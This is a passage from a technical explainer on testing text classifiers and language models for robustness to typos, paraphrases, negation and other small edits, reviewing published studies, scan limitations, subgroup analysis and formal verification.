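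Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, present MMT4NL, which borrows its categories from CheckList. They tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions. A script swapped neighbouring letters, and the researchers wrote all the other alterations by hand. These are the pass rates, in per cent, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

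| Task | Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Synonyms | 84 | 84 |
| Sentiment | Swapped letters | 84 | 86 |
| Questions without background | Swapped letters | 86 | 72 |
| Questions with background | Swapped letters | 94 | 92 |
| Questions without background | Added negation | 66 | 60 |
| Questions with background | Added negation | 84 | 64 |

With only 50 pairs, a pass rate of 84% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 92%, so most of the differences between the two models could be due to chance. Background information seems to help, probably because the model can recover a misspelt word from the passage. In one failure without background, Gemini reversed its answer about military applicants with multiple sclerosis when "sclerosis" was misspelt as "scleorsis".

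Some of the other failures may not be real failures. GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, which is a reasonable distinction. Racharak and colleagues suspect gender bias because "The traffic is heavy" was labelled negative and "She thinks the traffic is heavy" neutral. But the second sentence reports somebody's opinion, which could also explain the change. Comparing it with "He thinks the traffic is heavy" would show whether gender makes a difference.

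The low pass rates for negation may also be partly due to a flaw in the test. Under its formal rule, adding a negation should reverse the answer, but in the published example "common" becomes "not uncommon", which means much the same thing.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Tests published in 2026 suggest that language models handle changes in case and punctuation well but still have trouble with typing errors.

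*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 open-weight models identified what users wanted from a voice assistant. Among the 28 models that performed reasonably on clean text, converting the text to lower case caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing punctuation caused almost none. Typing errors had the largest and most variable effect. High accuracy on clean text did not guarantee robustness. Qwen2-7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

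The problem also occurs with French texts. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of six models, keyboard errors at the highest setting lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points. Within a model family, the larger models lost less accuracy.

Tasks that require reasoning suffer more. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one character in 10% of the words, which is far milder than Giskard's typing-error test. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of questions, which cover reading, everyday physics, likely continuations of a text and school mathematics:

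| Model | Clean text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026) was not clearly more robust than its GPT-4o (2024). Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 9.3 points when questions contained neighbouring-key errors, while GPT-4o's fell by 8.0. The OpenAI models answered only about 100 questions from each set, so that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy can't fall by more than the fail rate, the share of answers that change, so at least 9.3% of GPT-5.4's answers must have changed, which would exceed Giskard's 5% threshold.

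Some of the lost accuracy comes from outdated labels rather than model errors. If a swap turns "48" into "84" in a mathematics problem, the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Among problems that four smaller models had solved in their clean form, swapping characters led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when the swaps affected a number and in 33% when they did not. The 33% figure is better evidence of fragility because the numbers in those problems stayed the same.

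Zhu and colleagues also tried repairing the texts before the model answered. With Llama 3.1 8B, a spelling corrector recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on reading questions with neighbouring-key errors, but lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped. Asking the model to correct its own prompt reduced accuracy on reading questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage needed for the answer.

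### Typing errors and paraphrases compared

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of alteration and used six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each kind, it reports the drop in score from the most damaging alteration, averaged over the six sets. Word-level changes, such as typing errors and extra spaces, lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 percentage points, that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 9.3, and those of the smaller open models by 7.1 to 9.4. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7.

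These figures exaggerate the typical effect because they are based on the worst alteration. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, by about 2%. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. However, invalid alterations are unlikely to explain much of the loss, since judges found that 99.8% of the checked texts kept all the information needed for the answer.

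Romanou and colleagues also separate difficult questions from unstable answers. If *p*ᵢ is the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly, the variance of its results is

total variance = variance of *p*ᵢ + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The last term is zero if the model gets every version of a question right or every version wrong. It accounted for more than 25% of the variance in the commercial models and about half in most of the open ones.

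These shares can sound alarming even when few answers change. For two randomly chosen versions of a question, the probability that the model answers exactly one correctly is 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is twice the last term. A model with 85% accuracy has a total variance of 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13. If a quarter of that comes from unstable answers, the model answers exactly one version correctly in about 6% of pairs. Each version had only one run, so some of this instability may be randomness.

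Reasoning does not reliably make models more robust to text alterations. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from three word-level alterations fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5.4's loss was larger with reasoning than without it.

Newer models are not always more robust on other kinds of text either. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short computer programs would do. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 80% on altered tests, while the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano lost only 0.2 percentage points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. But code is so different from ordinary prose that these results are weak evidence of how models handle typing errors in a review.

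There is no good evidence that sensitivity to typing errors has disappeared, or even that it falls steadily with each new model. These studies measure lost accuracy, so their results are not directly comparable with LLMORPH's 18%. Showing a trend would require testing old and new models with the same relations, texts and number of runs.

### Altered health texts

A February 2026 study in *JMIR AI*, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, seems more reassuring. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a BERT model for medical text, on classifying sentiment and identifying the type of disease in a medical abstract. They also tested GPT and Llama on answering questions about a patient's notes. They added typing errors to the text, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words.

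They report that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases, and fell by more than half in 15. But these cases are not separate experiments. For classification, the researchers counted accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two as four cases, and they counted three measures for each question-answering experiment. Their count with one measure per experiment gives a clearer picture:

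| Alteration | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The models were stable or better in 40 of the 72 experiments, so the main conclusion still holds. However, all four collapses came from deleting words, which is not a fair test of invariance. In one altered question about a drug's effects, the key nouns were missing after "the patient's scleral" and "overall quality of". A model may reasonably answer such a question differently.

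A changed answer can be hard to interpret, as one of the improvements shows. The model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a tumour, but the expected label was "digestive system disease". When the program garbled words such as "cancer", the model gave the expected label, much as typing errors corrected DistilBERT's answer on the Holden Caulfield review. But the original answer was also defensible, because gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system.

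### Language models as judges of equivalence

LatticeFlow AI's current evaluation replaces the similarity cut-off with a judge, another language model that compares the two answers. In one illustrative example, a model gives the boiling point of water as 100 degrees Celsius, then gives 212 degrees Celsius when the question is paraphrased. The second answer gets 0 points because it contradicts the first. The company's page on the evaluation doesn't report results for any model.

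The judge gives 1 point for an equivalent answer and 0.5 for a partial match. If the final score is the average of these points, it does not equal the share of unchanged answers. A score of 0.7 could mean that 70 of 100 answers were equivalent and 30 were wrong, or that 40 were equivalent and 60 matched partially, so testers should report the three counts separately. LatticeFlow AI calls a score of 0.9 "highly robust", although Giskard's scan would report a fail rate of 10% as an issue.

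A language model used as a judge can itself be sensitive to wording. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers before and after small alterations. Paraphrases made little difference, but typos, scanning errors and irrelevant words made the grades less accurate, and synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Some of the synonyms had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so not all of the lost accuracy was due to the grader.

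Before relying on a judge, a tester can try it on pairs of answers that people have labelled as equivalent or different. The set should include pairs that give the same correct answer in different words, and pairs that are nearly identical except for a changed number or a missing "not". The tester can then estimate how often the judge will add false positives from the share of equivalent pairs it rejects, and how often it will miss violations from the share of different pairs it accepts.

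## Which weaknesses does a scan miss?

A scan looks for changed predictions, so it misses a wrong prediction that stays the same when the text is altered. For example, a sentiment classifier might react to the word "boring" but ignore "not", and so label "This thriller is not boring" negative. If the scan misspells "thriller" and the label stays negative, it records a pass. In 27% of the LLMORPH tests, the model passed although its answer to the source text was wrong.

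Real classifiers can do well on ordinary test sentences and still misread simple negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 small networks of each of four designs on film reviews from SST-2. All four designs reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but only 40% to 48% on generated sentences with a simple negation, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the generated sentences have doubtful labels. For example, one template can produce "This horror movie is not extremely bad" with the label "positive", though few readers would take it as positive. But the simplest design also scored only 63% on negated sentences from an existing hand-made collection. BERT did much better, with 79% on the generated sentences and 86% on the collected ones.

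A tester needs correct answers to find consistent errors. CheckList's minimum functionality tests supply them with little labelling work, because one template can produce many sentences with the same label. A template with slots for ten genres, three intensifiers and 20 adjectives gives 600 labelled sentences from one labelling decision. But one bad decision, like the one about "not extremely bad", can mislabel hundreds of sentences.

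### When the prediction should have changed

A classifier that ignores "not" labels both "This thriller is boring" and "This thriller is not boring" negative. An invariance test misses this error because it never compares sentences with opposite meanings.

*Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018), a study of logical inference, uses the term "insensitivity" for a model's tendency to keep its original label when the altered text closely resembles the source. With *c* for the correct label, as before, a tester can measure it like this:

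insensitivity rate = share of pairs with *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), among pairs with *c*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*)

For example, "A man is walking an animal" follows from "A man is walking a dog". If a program exchanges "dog" and "animal", the second sentence no longer follows from the first, since the animal might not be a dog. A model that relies on how many words the sentences share will probably still answer "follows". The study also considers whether the model makes this error because it saw "dog" and "animal" in only one order during training. A tester can check this by comparing error rates for word pairs in orders that do and don't occur in the training data.

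*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a model's errors "fickle" when its prediction changes without good reason and "obstinate" when its prediction stays the same although the correct label has changed. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Training for invariance teaches a model to give the same label to every text close to the original, even though some of those texts may mean something else. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that "good" and "bad" often have similar word vectors, so a model trained to ignore small changes in the vectors may learn to ignore the difference between praise and criticism.

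Their own results with such training are mixed. On generated negations, one design improved from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. On sentences that combine praise and criticism, another design fell from 47% to 29%. *Balanced Adversarial Training* proposes training on both kinds of example and reports that this makes models more robust to both. A developer who retrains a model to pass a scan should at least add tests in which the output should change.

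A pattern in the data may allow a model to ignore part of the input, but only a test of the model can show whether it does. In natural language inference (NLI), a model can often guess the right label from one of the two sentences alone, because the people who wrote the examples left patterns in it that hint at the label. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a simple model got right using such shortcuts, and edited the other sentence. A RoBERTa model that received both sentences did respond to the edits.

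Which alterations are suitable depends on the task. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) worked with questions that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. Adding a negation to these questions should not change the label, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. For medical questions, they left negation out because it made the labels ambiguous, as when "pain when straightening knee" becomes "no pain when straightening knee".

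### One random variant per text

If two of a text's 20 possible misspelt variants change the prediction, a scan that draws one at random misses both 90% of the time. More generally, if *m* of *N* variants change the prediction, the probability that *k* independent draws all miss is

(1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ

If two of a text's 20 possible variants expose a weakness, a program that draws variants at random has a 59% chance of missing both after five draws and a 35% chance after ten. It takes 22 draws to bring that chance below 10%, or 14 if the program never repeats a variant. Trying every variant is rarely possible, though. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose the positions of four errors in an 80-character review, even before counting the different errors possible at each position.

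When a scan tests one random variant of each text, the fail rate estimates average behaviour. A fail rate of 10% could mean that the model fails on two of every text's 20 variants, or that it fails on every variant of a tenth of the texts and never on the rest. An attacker who keeps trying variants can change every prediction in the first case, but only one in ten in the second.

Chen and colleagues measured both average and worst-case behaviour with RobTest. They took 1,000 film review sentences and made at least 100 misspelt variants of each at every level of severity. For the average score, they computed the share of variants that a RoBERTa model classified correctly. For the worst-case score, a sentence counted only if the model classified all its variants correctly. They also repeated the experiment with a search that estimates which words matter most to the prediction and puts the errors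 there. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Characters altered | Random, average | Random, worst case | Searched, average | Searched, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 5% | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |

At a 5% error rate, which is probably Giskard's setting, random errors lowered the model's accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Yet nearly 60% of the sentences had a variant that changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

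These two figures also imply that most variants of a fragile sentence cause no error. If the model misclassified every variant of the 4.7% of sentences it got wrong in clean form, the remaining errors make up 5.2% of all variants and are spread over 59.8% of the sentences. About 9% of the variants of a typical fragile sentence therefore cause an error, so testing one randomly drawn variant misses the weakness about 91% of the time.

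The errors found by search did more damage on average, but the random ones did more in the worst case. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the search altered only certain important words and so explored fewer possibilities. A developer may therefore learn a lot by repeating a random scan many times. In some of the worst cases, the errors may have destroyed the text's meaning, but this can't explain most of the drop, because annotators accepted 96% of the prediction-changing texts they checked at this severity.

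Testing more variants takes more computing time. A hundred variants of each of 1,000 texts require 100,000 predictions per transformation, which is easy for a small classifier but computationally heavy for a large language model. Ten seeds are a reasonable compromise. The developer can then report the average fail rate and the share of texts that failed at least once. The report should also state the number of seeds, because that share can only grow as seeds are added.

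An adversarial search takes more effort per text than a scan and usually needs the model's confidence scores. It also tends to produce more invalid texts, so somebody has to read the results. It is worthwhile for a spam filter or a hate speech detector, whose users have a motive to search for weaknesses themselves.

### Groups hidden in the average

A scan that checks only the overall fail rate can miss a weakness concentrated in one group. Suppose typing errors change 40 of 1,000 predictions. The fail rate is 4%, so a scan with a 5% threshold reports nothing, even if all 40 changes are among the 50 messages in one dialect, where the fail rate is 80%.

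If a group makes up a share *w* of the tested texts, the overall fail rate is

*w* × (rate in the group) + (1 − *w*) × (rate in the rest)

A group with *w* = 5% can therefore fail on every message without pushing the overall rate above 5%, as long as no predictions change for other groups.

Subgroup analysis means calculating the fail rate for each group separately. The tester has to know each text's group, and few datasets record the writer's dialect. A person can label the texts, which takes time. A program can also label them, but its mistakes will mix the groups and make the differences between them look smaller.

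Small groups are also hard to measure. If the model's prediction changes for 40 of 50 messages, the 95% interval for the rate of change is 67% to 89%, so the problem is obvious. If it changes for only five of 50, the interval is 4% to 21%, and the model may have no real problem with that group. With 50 changes in 500 messages, the interval narrows to between 8% and 13%, but if the dialect accounts for one message in 20, the tester has to sort about 10,000 messages to find 500. Testing ten transformations on eight groups means 80 comparisons, so a correction such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure becomes more important.

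A model may also fail speakers of a dialect by rating their messages as ruder than messages with the same content in the standard language, even if it is stable on dialect messages. Subgroup fail rates don't reveal this, because both texts in each pair are in the dialect. Testing for it would need a transformation that rewrites standard sentences in the dialect, and Giskard's 13 functions don't include one. Speakers of the dialect should check the rewritten sentences, since a caricature would be a poor test.

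### Texts and alterations that the scan never tries

Transformations that use word lists test only the words on the list, and only if they occur in the data. In one Giskard scan, the religion swap altered 22 texts. Suppose three of them mentioned Sikhs, and the swap changed the model's prediction for a third of all such texts. The model would still have a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of passing all three tests. If no text mentioned Sikhs, the scan would not test for this weakness. Templates such as "My neighbour is ___ and runs a bakery" solve this problem with little effort because a tester can insert every term equally often, but the sentences are less varied than real ones.

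Some transformations do little or nothing in certain languages. Arabic, Chinese and Hindi scripts have no capital letters, so the three case transformations alter only texts that contain a foreign name or an abbreviation in Latin letters. Typing errors also vary by language. Many people enter Chinese by typing the pronunciation and picking a character from a list, so a common mistake is a wrong character with the same sound, such as 在 ("at") for 再 ("again"), both pronounced *zài*. A transformation that makes typos from a map of neighbouring keys can't reproduce this mistake. Giskard's report lists only issues, so it doesn't show whether the model passed a transformation or the transformation altered no texts.

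Giskard's functions also don't change sentence structure. In the RobTest experiments, RoBERTa often failed on restructured sentences, but annotators rejected most of those they checked, so it is unclear how many of the failures showed a real weakness.

People often combine alterations that a scan tests one at a time. Someone writing on a phone may leave out capitals and the full stop, and mistype a word. Suppose a two-class model labels a review positive with a probability of 0.80, and lower case and a typing error each reduce this by 0.20. Either one alone leaves the probability at 0.60, so the label stays positive. If the effects add up, the two together reduce it to 0.40 and the label changes.

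Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical, since seven transformations can form 120 combinations of two or more, even if order doesn't matter. It makes more sense to write one custom transformation that imitates the phone user. Despite its name, TextAttack's CompositeTransformation class applies each transformation on a list separately and returns all the results, rather than applying them one after another to the same text.

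Even with a perfect set of transformations, a scan measures robustness only on texts like those in the table. Suppose a model has a fail rate of 20% on short messages and 3% on long ones. If 10% of the test texts are short, the overall rate is 4.7% and the model passes. If 60% of its users' messages are short, the rate in use is 13.2%. A developer who knows the real proportions can correct for this by weighting the two rates, but weighting can't correct for a type of message that is missing from the table.

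### Shifts in confidence

A scan of a classifier misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same, which matters if a system acts on the confidence. Suppose a website automatically removes a post when the model is at least 90% sure that it is offensive, and sends less certain cases to a moderator. If a typing error lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.75, the label is still "offensive", but the post stays online until a moderator reviews it. Scanning the whole system, with "remove", "review" and "keep" as the outputs, would catch this change.

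A model's confidence can also rise when it shouldn't. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and colleagues (2020) on the principle that a model should not become more confident when words are removed from its input. If deleting half the words makes a model more confident that one sentence follows from another, the model is probably relying on a few of the remaining words. Welbl and colleagues went beyond testing examples and used formal verification to prove that a model satisfies this principle.

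### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces a sample of altered texts with a mathematical proof about all inputs in a defined region. For language, it usually works on vectors. An embedding function *E* turns a sentence into a vector of *m* numbers, a point in a space with *m* dimensions, and a classifier *N* assigns a class to that point. The tester draws a region around the point, often a box that allows each number to vary between two limits. The verifier, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to show that

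*N*(*v*) = *N*(*E*(*x*)) for every point *v* in the region

The region contains infinitely many points, so the verifier can't try them one by one. A simple method, interval bound propagation, calculates with ranges instead. If one part of a network computes 2*x* − *y*, with *x* between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, the result must lie between 1 and 4. The verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "medical question" is higher than the highest possible score for "other", the class can't change anywhere in the region.

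Interval arithmetic is fast, but the range it computes can be wider than the true one. If a network computes *x* − *x* in two separate steps, with *x* between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. This extra width accumulates in deep networks, and the verifier may then fail to prove a true property. Complete verifiers avoid this by solving the problem exactly, but they take longer.

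Casadio and colleagues tested verification on the questions about whether a chatbot is a robot and on the medical questions. They tried small and large boxes of equal width in all directions, and boxes that just enclosed a sentence and several altered versions of it. The table shows the percentage of regions that ERAN, an incomplete verifier, proved stable, and the percentage of a large set of altered sentences that fell inside the regions, whether proved or not:

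| Region | Robot questions: proved | Altered sentences inside | Medical questions: proved | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small box | 88.7 | 1.95 | 97.9 | 0.09 |
| Large box | 0.0 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 28.5 |
| Box around altered versions | 1.8 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 28.7 |

The small boxes contained only ten of 11,209 altered medical questions, so they are not as good as they look. The large boxes are ten times as wide, and since the vectors have 30 dimensions, their volume is 10³⁰ times as great. They contain many more sentences but also many more points where the class might change.

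Boxes around altered versions are a better compromise, especially with a complete verifier. Marabou, which is complete for networks of this type, proved 11.7% of these regions stable for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones. Retraining the classifier on the worst points found in each region raised these figures to 45.1% and 82.2%.

Simply adding altered sentences to the training data, much as Martial and Xiao recommend for typing errors, reduced the share of regions that Marabou could prove stable on the medical questions from 61.6% to 38.2%. Accuracy on ordinary test questions dropped by only about one percentage point. Such training may well improve a scan result, since a scan samples the same kinds of alteration, but it gives no assurance about the points between those samples.

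### Why the region doesn't match the meaning

The proof covers a region of vectors, but the developer cares about sentences with the same meaning. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Verification can be needlessly strict because most points in a region correspond to no sentence. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe a region around the word "movie" that contains "film" and "cinema", and the model handles all three words correctly. If the predicted class changes in a tiny patch nearby that contains no word, the verifier can't certify any region that includes the patch, even though no user could type an input that lands there.

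The region also excludes many sentences with the same meaning. "The movie was good" and "an enjoyable thriller" express much the same opinion, but swapping single words for their neighbours can't turn one into the other. The proof gives no information about sentences outside the region.

The opposite error, in which a region includes sentences with a different meaning, is more worrying. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased question isn't about whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong.

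This can happen if the embedding function places unrelated sentences close together, or if the tester draws the region around altered versions that no longer mean the same as the original. To gauge the second risk, two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. They judged that 70% to 88% of the sentences rephrased by a language model kept the correct label, depending on the annotator and the dataset. They often disagreed about which ones, so these figures are rough.

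Few of the proved regions contained sentences known to belong to the other class. The worst result was three regions out of 3,400, and there were none for the medical questions. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a liar", an altered version of "Are you a liar". More regions may contain such sentences, because the check covered only sentences that the researchers had generated.

With the best settings, the proved regions contained 71% of the altered medical questions and 22% of the altered questions about robots. The same procedures produced these questions and shaped the regions, so the regions probably contain a smaller share of the questions real users ask.

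Network size also limits verification. The classifier that Casadio and colleagues verified has only two layers and takes 30 numbers as input. One of the best current verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, whereas BERT has about 110 million and modern language models have billions. Casadio and colleagues avoid this limit by leaving the large embedding model out of the proof, so nothing guarantees that a misspelt question will be mapped to the same region as the original.

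Randomised smoothing works with larger models such as BERT, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only with high probability. The method runs the model on many noisy copies of a text, takes the most common answer, and calculates how much the text can change before that answer might change too. Published versions need thousands of model runs for a single text.

Casadio and colleagues suggest verifying a small classifier and placing it in front of a large language model as a filter. The filter could send medical questions to a system with fixed, carefully written answers. It is guaranteed to recognise any question whose vector lies in a verified region, but the developer still depends on ordinary testing for all other questions.
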